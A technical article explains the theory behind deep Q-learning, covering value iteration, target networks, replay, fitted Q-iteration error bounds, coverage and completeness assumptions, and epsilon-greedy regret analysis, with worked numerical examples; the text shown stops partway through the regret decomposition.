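# Value iteration with deep networks as a theory of deep Q-learning: exploration, replay and function approximation

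## Value iteration, Q-learning and the parts of a deep Q-network

Deep Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method in which a neural network estimates how much reward each available action will bring over the long run, and an agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The best-known version is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015 as *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. With one set of hyperparameters, DQN learned 49 Atari 2600 games from screen pixels and played many of them at human level. The evidence for DQN was experimental, and most of the theory that followed is about a simpler algorithm, value iteration with a neural network, which replaces DQN's many small gradient steps with complete regressions. How far a proof about the simpler algorithm applies to DQN depends on where the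 two differ.

### The Bellman operator and value iteration

A Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r for each step, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a transition law that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. The Q-function of a policy, Q^π(s, a), is the expected sum of discounted rewards from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. Q∗ is the Q-function of the best policy. An agent that knows Q∗ can act optimally without planning ahead by choosing the action with the highest Q∗ value in each state.

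The Bellman optimality operator T∗ turns one Q-function into another:

(T∗Q)(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The expectation is over the reward and the next state. Q∗ is the only function that T∗ leaves unchanged. Value iteration starts from an arbitrary Q₀ and applies T∗ repeatedly, setting Q_{k+1} = T∗Q_k.

It converges because T∗ is a contraction. Take two Q-functions whose values differ by at most d at any state-action pair. At any next state their maxima also differ by at most d. The rewards cancel in the subtraction and the discount multiplies what remains, so after one application of T∗ the two functions differ by at most γd. With Q∗ as one of the two, this gives

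‖Q_k − Q∗‖∞ ≤ γ^k ‖Q₀ − Q∗‖∞

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute difference over all state-action pairs.

A two-state example shows the mechanics. In each of the states A and B the agent can stay or move to the other state. Staying in A pays 1, staying in B pays 4, and moving pays nothing. Let γ = 0.5. Staying in B forever is worth 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8, so moving there from A is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, and the other two entries of Q∗ follow. Value iteration from zero runs like this:

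| | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Q₁ | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Q₂ | 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Q₃ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Q∗ | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

In the second round, for instance, the entry for moving from A is 0 + 0.5 × max(4, 0) = 2. The largest error halves each round, exactly as fast as the bound guarantees. The greedy action in A is wrong after one round (stay) and right after two (move), although the values are still off by as much as 2. At γ = 0.99, the discount factor of the 2015 Atari agent, the bound guarantees a halved error only after 69 rounds.

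### Learning from samples

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, works from observed transitions alone. After each transition (s, a, r, s′) it moves one table entry a fraction α of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

With finitely many states and actions, the table converges to Q∗ if every entry receives infinitely many updates and α shrinks at a suitable rate. A table is impractical for Atari screens, so deep Q-learning replaces it with a network Q_θ with weights θ, and the update becomes a gradient step that moves Q_θ(s, a) towards the target.

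That substitution caused trouble well before DQN. *Neural Fitted Q Iteration* (Riedmiller, 2005) attributed this to the global way a network stores values. A weight change that corrects one state-action pair also shifts the values of unrelated pairs, and online training typically took tens of thousands of episodes. Riedmiller instead kept every transition and retrained on all of them. Each round uses the current network Q_k to compute a target for every stored transition, then trains for several passes over the full set to produce Q_{k+1}. This is fitted Q-iteration with a neural network as the regression method. Ernst and colleagues had recently proposed fitted Q-iteration with regression trees, and the wider family of fitted value iteration goes back to Gordon in 1995.

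The method needed strikingly little data for its time. On a noisy pole-balancing task, a network with two hidden layers of five neurons learned from random play that Riedmiller had collected in advance. With 50 episodes, about 300 transitions, 23 of 50 runs produced a policy that balanced the pole for the full 300 seconds in every test. With 200 episodes, all 50 runs did. On harder tasks, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill, random play did not reach enough of the state space, so Riedmiller added transitions gathered by the current greedy policy. On the hill-climbing task, one round of refitting followed each episode, so this variant alternated between acting and refitting much as DQN does.

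### The DQN loop

DQN also stores transitions and keeps its targets fixed for a while, but it never trains to completion. One pass through the loop, with the settings Mnih and colleagues used for Atari, goes as follows.

1. The agent observes the state s (the last four frames) and follows an epsilon-greedy policy: with probability ε it takes a random action, otherwise the action with the highest Q_θ(s, a). Mnih and colleagues lowered ε linearly from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first million frames and held it there.
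2. It stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer that holds the most recent one million.
3. It draws a minibatch of 32 transitions uniformly at random from the buffer.
4. For each one it computes the target Y = r + γ max_a′ Q_θ⁻(s′, a′), where θ⁻ are the weights of the target network, a frozen copy of the Q-network. If the game ended on that transition, Y is just r.
5. It takes one gradient step on θ to reduce the squared difference between Q_θ(s, a) and Y, and leaves θ⁻ alone.
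6. At every refresh, 10,000 steps apart, it copies θ into θ⁻.

Steps 3 to 5 happen once every four actions. They also start late. CleanRL's *Deep Q-Learning (DQN)*, the documentation of a widely used set of reference implementations, lists a learning start of 50,000 for the 2015 agent.

### Why each outer round is a regression problem

The theory rests on an identity that takes one line to derive. Fix the frozen network Q⁻ and a state-action pair (s, a). The only random things left in the target Y are the reward and the next state, and their average is by definition the Bellman operator applied to Q⁻:

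E[ Y | s, a ] = E[ r + γ max_a′ Q⁻(s′, a′) | s, a ] = (T∗Q⁻)(s, a)

So T∗Q⁻ is what statisticians call the regression function, the conditional mean of a noisy response given the input. Least squares estimates exactly that. For any candidate function f, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[ (Y − f(s, a))² ] = E[ (f(s, a) − (T∗Q⁻)(s, a))² ] + E[ Var(Y | s, a) ]

The variance does not depend on f, so the best f is the one closest to T∗Q⁻ in mean square over the training data. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* that if the network class contains T∗Q⁻, solving the regression perfectly amounts to one step of value iteration. Bellman completeness is the requirement that the class contain T∗Q⁻, at least approximately, for every Q⁻ in the class.

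The two-state example illustrates the identity if moving from A succeeds only half the time and Q₂ is frozen as the target. A failed move leaves the agent in A, where the best value is 2, so Y = 0.5 × 2 = 1. A successful move gives Y = 0.5 × 6 = 3. Neither target equals T∗Q₂ for that state and action, but their mean, 2, does. Regression on many such transitions finds this mean without using the transition probabilities.

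The identity has two limits. First, it needs squared loss, but Mnih and colleagues clipped the error term to lie between −1 and 1, which amounts to an absolute-value loss for larger errors. With widely scattered targets, the minimiser is then no longer the conditional mean. Second, the identity gives an unbiased estimate of T∗Q⁻, not Q∗. Errors in Q⁻ pass through the maximum, which favours values that happen to be too high. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) calculate that if m actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, or 0.82 for ten actions. DQN overestimated its values in all 49 games they tested.

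### The extra variance term

Suppose there were no frozen copy, and the target used the same weights θ as the prediction. The natural aim would be to make the squared Bellman error small, that is, the mean square of Q_θ − T∗Q_θ, which is zero at Q∗. But the sampled loss has a different expectation:

E[ (Y_θ − Q_θ(s, a))² ] = E[ (Q_θ(s, a) − (T∗Q_θ)(s, a))² ] + E[ Var(Y_θ | s, a) ]

This is the same decomposition as before, except that the variance now depends on θ. An optimiser can therefore lower the loss without getting closer to Q∗, by making the values of the possible next states more similar. In the modified example, the targets 1 and 3 have variance 1. Pulling the estimated values of A and B together would reduce it, although B really is worth more. Freezing the target makes the variance constant again, and Fan and colleagues offer this as a statistical justification for the target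 network.

The justification is incomplete as an account of DQN. The variance causes problems when the optimiser differentiates through the target, but Q-learning with a network treats Y as a given number at each step and differentiates only Q_θ(s, a). The expected update therefore depends on the mean of Y and not on its variance, with or without a frozen copy. The Atari games that van Hasselt and colleagues used were also deterministic, so there is little variance to begin with, apart from whatever four frames fail to reveal about the state of the game. Freezing certainly keeps the regression loss fixed for the length of an outer round, whereas without the frozen copy each gradient step changes the loss that the next step will descend.

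### One algorithm with an adjustable inner loop

This suggests writing DQN as two nested loops. At the start of outer round k, the target network takes the current weights. The inner loop then takes M gradient steps on the regression loss with that target, and the resulting weights start round k + 1. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) describes the outer loop as value iteration and the inner loop as stochastic gradient descent towards T∗Q_k. Setting M = 1 keeps the target current and gives Q-learning, a fixed M above 1 gives DQN, and solving each regression completely gives fitted Q-iteration.

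The same paper has a short inequality that separates the work of the two loops. Let E_k be the largest error of the Q-function at the start of round k, and let η_k be the expected largest gap between what the inner loop returns and the exact T∗Q_k. The triangle inequality and the contraction then give, in expectation,

E_{k+1} ≤ γ E_k + η_k

This analysis does not depend on which optimiser the inner loop uses. If η_k never exceeds some η, the accumulated error is at most η/(1 − γ) in the long run, or 100η at γ = 0.99. Weissmann and colleagues work with tables, though, where the inner loop can visit every entry and shrink the largest gap. Regression with a network controls the average squared gap over its training data, which can be small even when the error is large at a state-action pair the data rarely cover. Much of the theory of fitted Q-iteration concerns how to use this average to bound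 the errors that matter for the policy.

The value of M in the 2015 agent is unclear. Mnih and colleagues measured the 10,000 in parameter updates, so M = 10,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe the same setting as 10,000 frames, which would make M only 625, with four frames to an action and four actions to a gradient step. The Stable-Baselines3 library (*Source code for stable_baselines3.dqn.dqn*) has a default refresh interval of 10,000 environment steps and takes one gradient step every four, so M = 2,500. CleanRL refreshes every 1,000 steps. Over the 200 million frames that van Hasselt and colleagues used for training, the two readings of the original number give about 1,250 and 20,000 outer rounds. If every round were exact, even 1,250 rounds at γ = 0.99 would shrink the starting error by a factor of nearly 300,000. The starting error therefore matters little on either reading, and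 the outcome depends on the accuracy of the individual rounds.

With a table, the regression loss is convex, so enough well-tuned gradient steps reach the minimiser. With a network, the loss is non-convex, so a complete fit is not guaranteed however large M is. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this when they pass from DQN to fitted Q-iteration, but they assume that the target network is frozen for long enough and set the non-convexity aside.

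### The finite-horizon version

Some of the theory drops the discount and lets every episode end after H steps. The agent then needs a separate Q-function Q_h for each step h, because the same state is worth less when little time remains. The Bellman operator becomes

(T∗_h Q)(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

and the value after the last step is zero. Least-squares value iteration works backwards. It fits Q_H to the final rewards, then fits Q_{H−1} to the reward at step H − 1 plus the maximum of the fitted Q_H at the next state, and so on down to Q₁. If every fit is exact, a single backward sweep produces the optimal Q-functions, with no need for a contraction. In the original two-state example with H = 3, the sweep ends at values of 5 and 8 for staying and moving in A, and 12 and 4 in B.

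Liu, Viano and Cevher (2022), in *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ε-Greedy Exploration*, run such a sweep in every episode. They draw from the replay memory a minibatch whose size grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, fit H networks from the last step to the first, and then play one episode with an epsilon-greedy policy. They state that this differs from DQN's single gradient step. They also note the extra variance term in their loss. This term cannot affect the fit at step h, because the sweep has already fixed the values for step h + 1, which makes the variance a constant.

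### The usual substitutions

Between DQN as people run it and the algorithms in the proofs stand three replacements.

- Independent samples take the place of minibatches from a replay buffer of overlapping, correlated experience.
- An exact minimiser of the regression loss takes the place of M gradient steps.
- A fixed distribution over state-action pairs takes the place of epsilon-greedy exploration, whose data change as the network learns.

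Fan and colleagues make all three and draw a fresh sample from the same distribution in every round. Liu and colleagues keep the epsilon-greedy policy and require the replayed samples to be independent, but allow their distributions to differ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) keep the gradient steps in *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks*. They write DQN as an explicit double loop with epsilon-greedy data, but assume that each minibatch consists of independent draws from the long-run distribution of the current policy. Their agent also picks its greedy actions with the frozen network, whereas the 2015 agent used the network being trained. Weissmann and colleagues also keep the gradient steps but do not use a neural network. They let the sampling depend on the past as long as every state-action pair retains some minimum probability.

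## Error bounds for fitted Q-iteration on a fixed data distribution

If every outer round solves its regression exactly and all the data come from one fixed distribution σ over state-action pairs, deep Q-learning reduces to a sequence of regressions. Proofs about this sequence have two parts. The statistical part bounds the gap between the fitted Q_{k+1} and its target T∗Q_k after n samples. The propagation part traces the effect of these gaps through later rounds to the final policy.

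### How regression errors add up

Propagation is simplest when the bound concerns the largest error. If no round misses its target by more than η at any state-action pair, the earlier recursion for the largest error, E_{k+1} ≤ γE_k + η, unrolls to

E_k ≤ γ^k E₀ + (1 + γ + … + γ^{k−1}) η ≤ γ^k E₀ + η/(1 − γ)

This is a bound on values, whereas the reward depends on the greedy policy π_k, which takes the action with the highest Q_k. Suppose π_k picks action a although a∗ is best. Then Q_k(s, a) ≥ Q_k(s, a∗), and since each of these numbers is off by at most E_k, a is worse than a∗ by at most 2E_k. The agent may repeat such a mistake at every later step, for a discounted total of 2E_k(γ + γ² + …) = 2γE_k/(1 − γ). Putting the two steps together,

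‖Q∗ − Q^{π_k}‖∞ ≤ 2γη/(1 − γ)² + 2γ^{k+1}E₀/(1 − γ)

The bound is loose even in the original two-state example. After one exact round the largest error is 4, so the bound allows a loss of 8. The greedy policy wrongly stays in A, but this lowers each entry of its Q-function by at most 1.

The bound is very pessimistic when the horizon is long. At γ = 0.99, the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 19,800, so a regression error of 0.01 per round raises the bound to 198. Rewards between −1 and 1 give values between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200.

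### Why averaged errors need coverage

Regression keeps the mean squared error over the data small, but it does not keep η small. Suppose a fitted network is off by 10 at a state-action pair that makes up one in 10,000 of the training samples, and is exact everywhere else. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.1. But if a policy visits this pair half the time, the average error over its visits is 5, and if the network's value is too high there, the greedy policy will tend to visit the pair more often.

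To bound an error f under the distribution ν that some policy visits, the proofs change distributions with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

E_ν|f| ≤ ( E_σ[(ν/σ)²] )^{1/2} · ( E_σ[f²] )^{1/2}

Here ν/σ is the ratio of the two densities. Regression makes the last factor small, and the factor before it accounts for evaluating the error under a distribution other than that of the training data. A concentrability coefficient bounds that earlier factor for every policy at once. Munos and Szepesvári (2008) proved an error-propagation result of this kind for fitted value iteration, and Fan and colleagues adapt it to Q-functions.

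The recursion determines which distributions matter. Write ϱ_{k+1} = T∗Q_k − Q_{k+1} for the regression error and P^πQ for the expected value of Q one step later under policy π. Then at every state-action pair

γP^{π_k}(Q∗ − Q_k) + ϱ_{k+1} ≤ Q∗ − Q_{k+1} ≤ γP^{π∗}(Q∗ − Q_k) + ϱ_{k+1}

After unrolling, the error of an early round enters the final loss at the pairs an agent would reach by following one policy after another: the optimal policy in the upper bound, the successive greedy policies in the lower. Nobody knows the greedy policies in advance, so the condition takes the worst case over all sequences. Let c(m) be the largest price that any sequence of m policies can produce, starting from a chosen evaluation distribution μ. The coefficient that Fan and colleagues use is

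φ = (1 − γ)² Σ_{m≥1} m γ^{m−1} c(m)

The weights sum to one, so φ is a weighted average of the c(m), and at γ = 0.99 the average m under these weights is 199. Keeping φ small therefore requires data that cover the state-action pairs any behaviour could reach after about 200 steps. The smallest possible value of φ is 1. With N state-action pairs and uniform data, φ can approach √N. It can be infinite if states are continuous and some action always leads to the same next state, because that state then has positive probability under the transition but zero probability under any σ that has a density.

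When φ is finite, the mean loss over pairs drawn from μ satisfies

‖Q∗ − Q^{π_k}‖_{1,μ} ≤ 2φγε/(1 − γ)² + 4γ^{k+1}R_max/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest root-mean-square regression error of any round and R_max bounds the size of the rewards. This has the form of the largest-error bound, with φε in place of η and the starting error E₀ at its maximum of 2R_max/(1 − γ).

### The theorem for ReLU networks

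The remaining step is to bound ε for a neural network. Fan and colleagues assume that each state is a vector of r numbers between 0 and 1 and that there are finitely many actions. They give each action its own network of ReLU units, which output max(u, 0) for input u. Most weights are zero, and none exceeds 1 in absolute value. Each round draws n new independent transitions from σ. These transitions are also independent of the frozen network, so each round is an ordinary regression problem with a fixed target function.

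Their version of Bellman completeness requires T∗ to turn every network in the class into a composition of Hölder-smooth functions. Hölder smoothness measures how many bounded derivatives a function has, and it can be fractional. Smoothness 1 means a bounded slope, and smoothness 2.5 means two bounded derivatives, the second of which changes between two points by at most a constant times the square root of the distance between them. A composition builds a function of many inputs in stages. Each component of a stage may depend on only a few of that stage's inputs, and the number it depends on is the effective dimension d.

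The rate comes from balancing two errors. (From here to the end of the table, s stands for smoothness, not for a state.) Ignoring logarithms, a network with N nonzero weights can approximate a target of smoothness s in d dimensions to within about N^{−s/d}, and estimating N weights from n noisy samples adds a squared error of about N/n. Setting N^{−2s/d} equal to N/n gives N = n^{d/(2s+d)} and a root-mean-square error of order n^{−s/(2s+d)}. With |A| actions, the theorem then reads

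‖Q∗ − Q^{π_k}‖_{1,μ} ≤ const · φγ/(1 − γ)² · |A| · (log n)^c · n^{−s/(2s+d)} + 4γ^{k+1}R_max/(1 − γ)²

for some constant power c. Fan and colleagues call the first term the statistical error and the second the algorithmic error. When the target has several stages, the slowest one sets the rate, although their text calls it the fastest. (The theorem as printed also sets the smoothness of the last stage to 1, where the proof uses its actual value.)

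| Smoothness s | Effective dimension d | Rate | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times |
| 2 | 10 | n^(−1/7) | 128 times |
| 1 | 10 | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times |
| 1 | 100 | n^(−1/102) | about 5 × 10³⁰ times |

For Hölder-smooth targets, this is the best rate that any method can achieve in each regression, though a different reinforcement learning algorithm might still need less data. The table also shows how much the rate depends on the compositional structure. The 2015 Atari network received 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 pixel values, so the theorem gives a useful bound there only if T∗Q breaks down into components with very few inputs. Fan and colleagues assume this and do not check it for any game.

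The algorithmic term contains no unknown constants. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, it equals 40,000 × 0.99^{k+1}, while values range up to 100. The term exceeds 200 until about round 527, so until then the bound is weaker than the trivial bound. It falls below 1 only after about 1,055 rounds, and is 0.14 at 1,250 rounds, the lower of the two estimates for the Atari agent.

The statistical term is the greater obstacle. Even with perfect coverage (φ = 1), ε must be below 1/19,800 to keep the loss from regression errors below 1. At the fairly generous rate n^{−1/4}, ignoring constants and logarithms, that requires about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ samples in every round. The 200 million frames of Atari training contain only 50 million transitions in total. The theorem describes how errors scale with data, smoothness and horizon, but its bound is far too loose to predict that DQN would learn from the data it had.

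### Whether the theorem justifies replay and target networks

Fan and colleagues present their analysis as a justification of both devices. Their theorem partly justifies the target network by showing that repeated regression on frozen targets leads to a good policy under the stated assumptions. But there is no matching theorem for an agent without the frozen copy, so the analysis cannot show that freezing the target improves on updating it at every step.

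Replay has weaker support because the theorem contains no buffer. Its bound does not depend on how many transitions a buffer holds, how old they are or which policies produced them. The case for replay rests on an informal argument that a buffer of a million transitions, filled by an epsilon-greedy policy, should behave much like independent sampling from an exploratory distribution. Random minibatches break up the order of experience, but they cannot add information that the stored transitions lack. The analysis does not prove that epsilon-greedy play fills the buffer with sufficiently varied transitions, but takes this as given in its coverage assumption.

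Drawing fresh samples in every round is also far from what DQN does. The 2015 agent adds either 2,500 or 40,000 transitions between refreshes of the frozen network, depending on how one reads the refresh interval. Consecutive rounds therefore share at least 96% of a full buffer, and the frozen network has already trained on most of the next round's data. Fan and colleagues state that their proof would extend to a fixed dataset with the techniques of Antos and colleagues (2008), who analysed repeated regression on a single trajectory from a fixed policy, but they do not give the extended proof. Dependence between samples is a separate problem that also affects the rates.

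An appendix to the same paper removes the most obviously unrealistic assumption by replacing the exact minimiser with M gradient steps, each on a new independent sample. The network has one hidden layer, wide enough that training stays close to a linear model around the initial weights, and its width grows in proportion to M. The statistical error then shrinks like M^{−1/8}, so halving it takes 256 times as many steps and a network 256 times as wide. The algorithm also differs from DQN in new respects. Every round restarts from the same random weights and returns the average of the weights over its steps, whereas DQN carries its current weights into the next round.

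### Whether coverage is necessary

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked which of the two main assumptions, coverage and completeness, a proof could do without. They work with a simpler setting: a finite class of candidate Q-functions, a single dataset that serves for every round, and a concentrability coefficient C such that no policy, at any time step, visits any pair more than C times as often as the data do. If the class is complete, fitted Q-iteration comes within a fraction ε of the largest possible value once n is of order

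C · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

where |F| is the number of candidates and δ the allowed probability of failure. The error shrinks like n^{−1/2}. Munos and Szepesvári and Antos and colleagues had obtained n^{−1/4} in related settings, although their results also covered infinite classes.

A coverage assumption is hard to avoid, and collecting better data does not always help. In one counterexample, each action leads to a different branch of a tree, and only the leaves give reward. Each leaf gives reward 1 with probability 1/2, except one where the probability is slightly higher. With two actions and depth 1/(1 − γ), the tree has 2¹⁰⁰ leaves at γ = 0.99, and an algorithm has to try essentially all of them to find the best one. This remains true even if the algorithm can choose its own data distribution or explore freely, and if its candidate functions satisfy both realizability (Q∗ is among them)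 and completeness. Concentrability is therefore partly an assumption about the environment, since C is exponentially large in this tree for every data distribution.

C can be much smaller in other environments. Chen and Jiang show that if the images an agent sees come from a small number of hidden states, as in a gridworld rendered in pixels, some mixture of policies always yields data with C no larger than the number of hidden states times the number of actions. The agent still has to find such a mixture, but in a maze of 100 cells with four actions it would give C of at most 400, however many different images the maze can produce.

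Another way to handle poor data coverage is to change the algorithm. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) modifies the batch update to make it robust to such data, with guarantees that extend to function approximation. DQN's update has no such modification.

### Whether completeness is necessary

Adding functions to a complete class can make it incomplete. In the original two-state example, the class containing only Q∗ is complete because T∗Q∗ = Q∗. If we add the function that is zero everywhere, the class is no longer complete, because applying T∗ to that function gives Q₁, with entries 1, 0, 4 and 0, and Q₁ is not in the class.

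Suppose fitted Q-iteration starts at zero, with unlimited data spread evenly over the four pairs. The regression picks whichever member of the class is closer to Q₁. The zero function has a total squared error of 17 and Q∗ has 40, so the regression returns the zero function in this round and every later one. The algorithm therefore never finds Q∗, even though Q∗ is in the class and the data cover every pair.

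A different algorithm would easily find Q∗ in such a small problem. But Chen and Jiang conjectured that, in general, no algorithm can succeed with only realizability and coverage if it accesses states only through the candidates' values. They also showed that two standard ways of constructing a counterexample could not prove this conjecture.

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, avoided the completeness assumption by requiring stricter coverage. Their algorithm runs a tournament between candidate Q-functions. For each pair of candidates, it rounds their values, groups the state-action pairs on which both rounded candidates are constant, and applies an estimated Bellman update that is constant within each group. This update is a contraction, so it can be used to detect a wrong candidate whenever the opponent is Q∗. The algorithm selects the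 candidate whose largest discrepancy from its update, over all opponents, is smallest.

The error shrinks only as n^{−1/4}, and the required sample size grows as (1 − γ)^{−8}. The algorithm also compares every pair of candidates, which is infeasible when the candidates are the weight settings of a neural network. The coverage condition requires that no single transition be much more likely to reach a state than the data are to contain it. In a deterministic game, each transition reaches its next state with probability one, so the coverage coefficient is at least the number of states that transitions can reach.

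*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) then proved the conjecture for the usual notion of coverage. The proof constructs problems with two actions, two candidate functions and C ≤ 16, in which the candidates include the Q-function of every policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as S^{1/3}, where S is the number of states. With fewer samples, its expected loss is a constant fraction of the largest possible value. The problems are hard because the data include states that no policy can reach, and the candidates' values make these states look like states that matter.

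A second theorem by Foster and colleagues covers data collected by a mixture of policies, which, like the data in a replay buffer, contains only visited states. The required sample size grows at least like the smallest of S^{1/3}/(log S)², 2^{C/32} and 2^{1/(1−γ)}. This rules out a general guarantee in which the sample size grows only polynomially with C, 1/(1 − γ) and the logarithm of the number of candidates, but not one in which it grows exponentially with C or 1/(1 − γ). The theorem does not show that completeness in particular is needed, since stricter coverage also suffices. It also does not apply directly to DQN, which, unlike a batch algorithm, can keep collecting data.

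### When the environment makes the targets smooth

The remaining hope for completeness is that the environment supplies it. Fan and colleagues give a simple argument for this. Written out,

(T∗f)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ ∫ max_a′ f(s′, a′) P(s′ | s, a) ds′

and the current state s appears only in the expected reward r and the transition density P. If both vary smoothly with s, then so does T∗f, however rough the bounded function f may be. Random transitions average the roughness away.

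Deterministic transitions involve no such averaging. If the next state is h(s, a), then T∗f contains max_a′ f(h(s, a), a′), which has kinks wherever the best action changes. Fan and colleagues argue that their assumption can still hold, because each ReLU network has a bounded slope. Even then, the smoothness is only 1, and the rate falls to n^{−1/(2+r)} unless there is further structure. The argument also has a gap, because the theorem treats the slope bounds as constants, but networks in the class can become steeper as their depth and width grow with n. Completeness must therefore still be assumed for Atari games, which are deterministic.

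Qi (2026), in *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces*, analyzes the opposite case, in which noise acts everywhere. The state follows a continuous-time diffusion with known dynamics, and the agent holds each action for a short interval Δ. The main condition is uniform ellipticity, which means that noise of at least some minimum strength acts in every direction, at every state and under every action. The drift, noise and reward must also be bounded, Hölder-smooth with exponent α in time and state, and Lipschitz (of bounded slope) in state and action.

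Under these conditions, one Bellman update turns a function that is only Lipschitz in the state into one with smoothness 2 + α. Taking the maximum over actions creates kinks, which the noise then smooths. There is no noise in the action variable, so the result stays only Lipschitz in the action. Fan and colleagues assume smoothness in the state, whereas Qi derives it from the problem's dynamics.

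The gain is a smaller network. For accuracy ε, d state dimensions and d_a action dimensions, the required width is of order

ε^{−d/(2+α)} Δ^{−(3+α)d/(4+2α)} + (εΔ)^{−d_a}

With six state dimensions and α close to 1, halving ε multiplies the first term by about 4, compared with 64 for targets that are only Lipschitz. But halving the time step Δ multiplies the same term by about 16, because the noise acts for less time.

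Some of that gain depends on further assumptions. The width is the sum of a state term and an action term because Qi assumes that the network can handle states and actions separately. Qi also assumes that training keeps the learned functions as regular as the true ones. Unlike an ordinary Q-network, this network takes the previous Q-function as its input, measured at a fixed set of points, and returns the next one. The number of points still grows with the product of a state term and an action term. The points must also be evenly spaced, and Qi rejects replay buffers as a source of them because random samples leave clusters and gaps. Qi explicitly makes no claim that Q-learning from samples converges.

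## Regret bounds when the network collects its own data by epsilon-greedy exploration

The error bounds for fitted Q-iteration assume a given dataset, whereas DQN collects its own data with an epsilon-greedy policy. Performance in this setting is usually measured by regret, the total reward the agent loses over T episodes relative to the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per episode tends to zero. Liu and colleagues proved such a bound for deep networks that learn by value iteration from epsilon-greedy data. How fast regret grows depends heavily on how many exploratory actions in a row the task requires.

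### The algorithm, line by line

Each episode lasts H steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The algorithm takes as input a class of networks, the number of episodes T, a fixed ε and a replay ratio ϱ between 0 and 1. Episode t runs as follows.

1. The algorithm takes a minibatch from the replay memory, with ϱt transitions (rounded up) for each step h.
2. It runs the backward sweep of least-squares value iteration on this minibatch, which gives a network Q̂_h for each step. The analysis assumes that every fit is the exact minimiser. The networks can only output values between 0 and H.
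3. It chooses the greedy policy with probability 1 − ε and "any policy" with probability ε.
4. It plays the episode, stores the H new transitions and draws the next minibatch.

With ϱ = 0.1, this minibatch holds 10,000 transitions for each step by episode 100,000, compared with 32 in DQN's minibatch. If episodes last 20 steps, a single pass through every minibatch up to that point processes about 10¹⁰ transitions, while an agent that draws 32 transitions every four steps processes 1.6 × 10⁷ over the same episodes.

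Liu and colleagues allow any policy in the exploratory branch (line 3), but an arbitrary policy might never try some actions. Their proof uses the ordinary epsilon-greedy rule, which gives each of the A actions probability at least ε/A at every step, so line 3 should be read as that rule.

### Besov and Barron spaces

The theorem for deep networks assumes that the Bellman operator T∗_h maps every function with values between 0 and H to a function that lies in a Besov space and has norm below a fixed bound. Here α is the smoothness of the resulting functions (not a learning rate), and d is the dimension of the state-action input.

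A Besov space measures a function's smoothness by how much the function changes when its input shifts by a small distance t. The function has smoothness α if the size of these changes shrinks like t^α, with differences of differences used for higher smoothness. A second parameter, p, determines how size is measured over the whole input space. When p = ∞, the size is the largest change, which for non-integer α gives the Hölder smoothness of the earlier theorems. When p is finite, the size is an average, so the function may be rough in a few places.

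If a function of one variable jumps from 0 to 1, shifting it by t changes its value by 1 on a stretch of length t and nowhere else. The largest change is 1 however small t is, so the smoothness is 0 for p = ∞. The mean change is t, so the smoothness is 1 for p = 1. Q-functions can easily have such jumps, for instance between a state just short of a ledge and one just past it. The theorem requires α > d(1/p − 1/4), which for d = 10 and p = 1 means α > 7.5. Functions in that space are certain to be continuous only above α = d/p = 10, so the theorem covers some discontinuous functions. Deep networks also have an advantage on these spaces. *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (2023) explains that linear estimators, which include kernel regression, cannot reach the optimal rate on them.

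In one respect this assumption is stronger than the completeness condition of Fan and colleagues, which requires the operator to produce smooth targets only from networks in the class. Here the operator must produce a smooth target from every bounded function, which generally rules out deterministic transitions.

The second theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and uses a Barron space. A Barron function is an average of infinitely many ReLU units b · max(w·x + c, 0), where the mean of |b|(‖w‖₁ + |c|) is finite. The average of m randomly sampled units approximates this function with a mean squared error of order 1/m in any input dimension.

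### How the regret splits

Let Γ_h = T∗_hQ̂_{h+1} − Q̂_h be the Bellman error at step h, which is positive where the network falls below its target. The regret is then at most

Σ_t Σ_h ( E_π∗[Γ_h] − Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ) + martingale term + εHT

where the expectation follows the optimal policy π∗ and the pairs (s_h, a_h) follow the current greedy policy. The martingale term collects the differences between what happens in an episode and what one would expect given the past. These largely cancel, and with high probability they add up to no more than order √(H³T).

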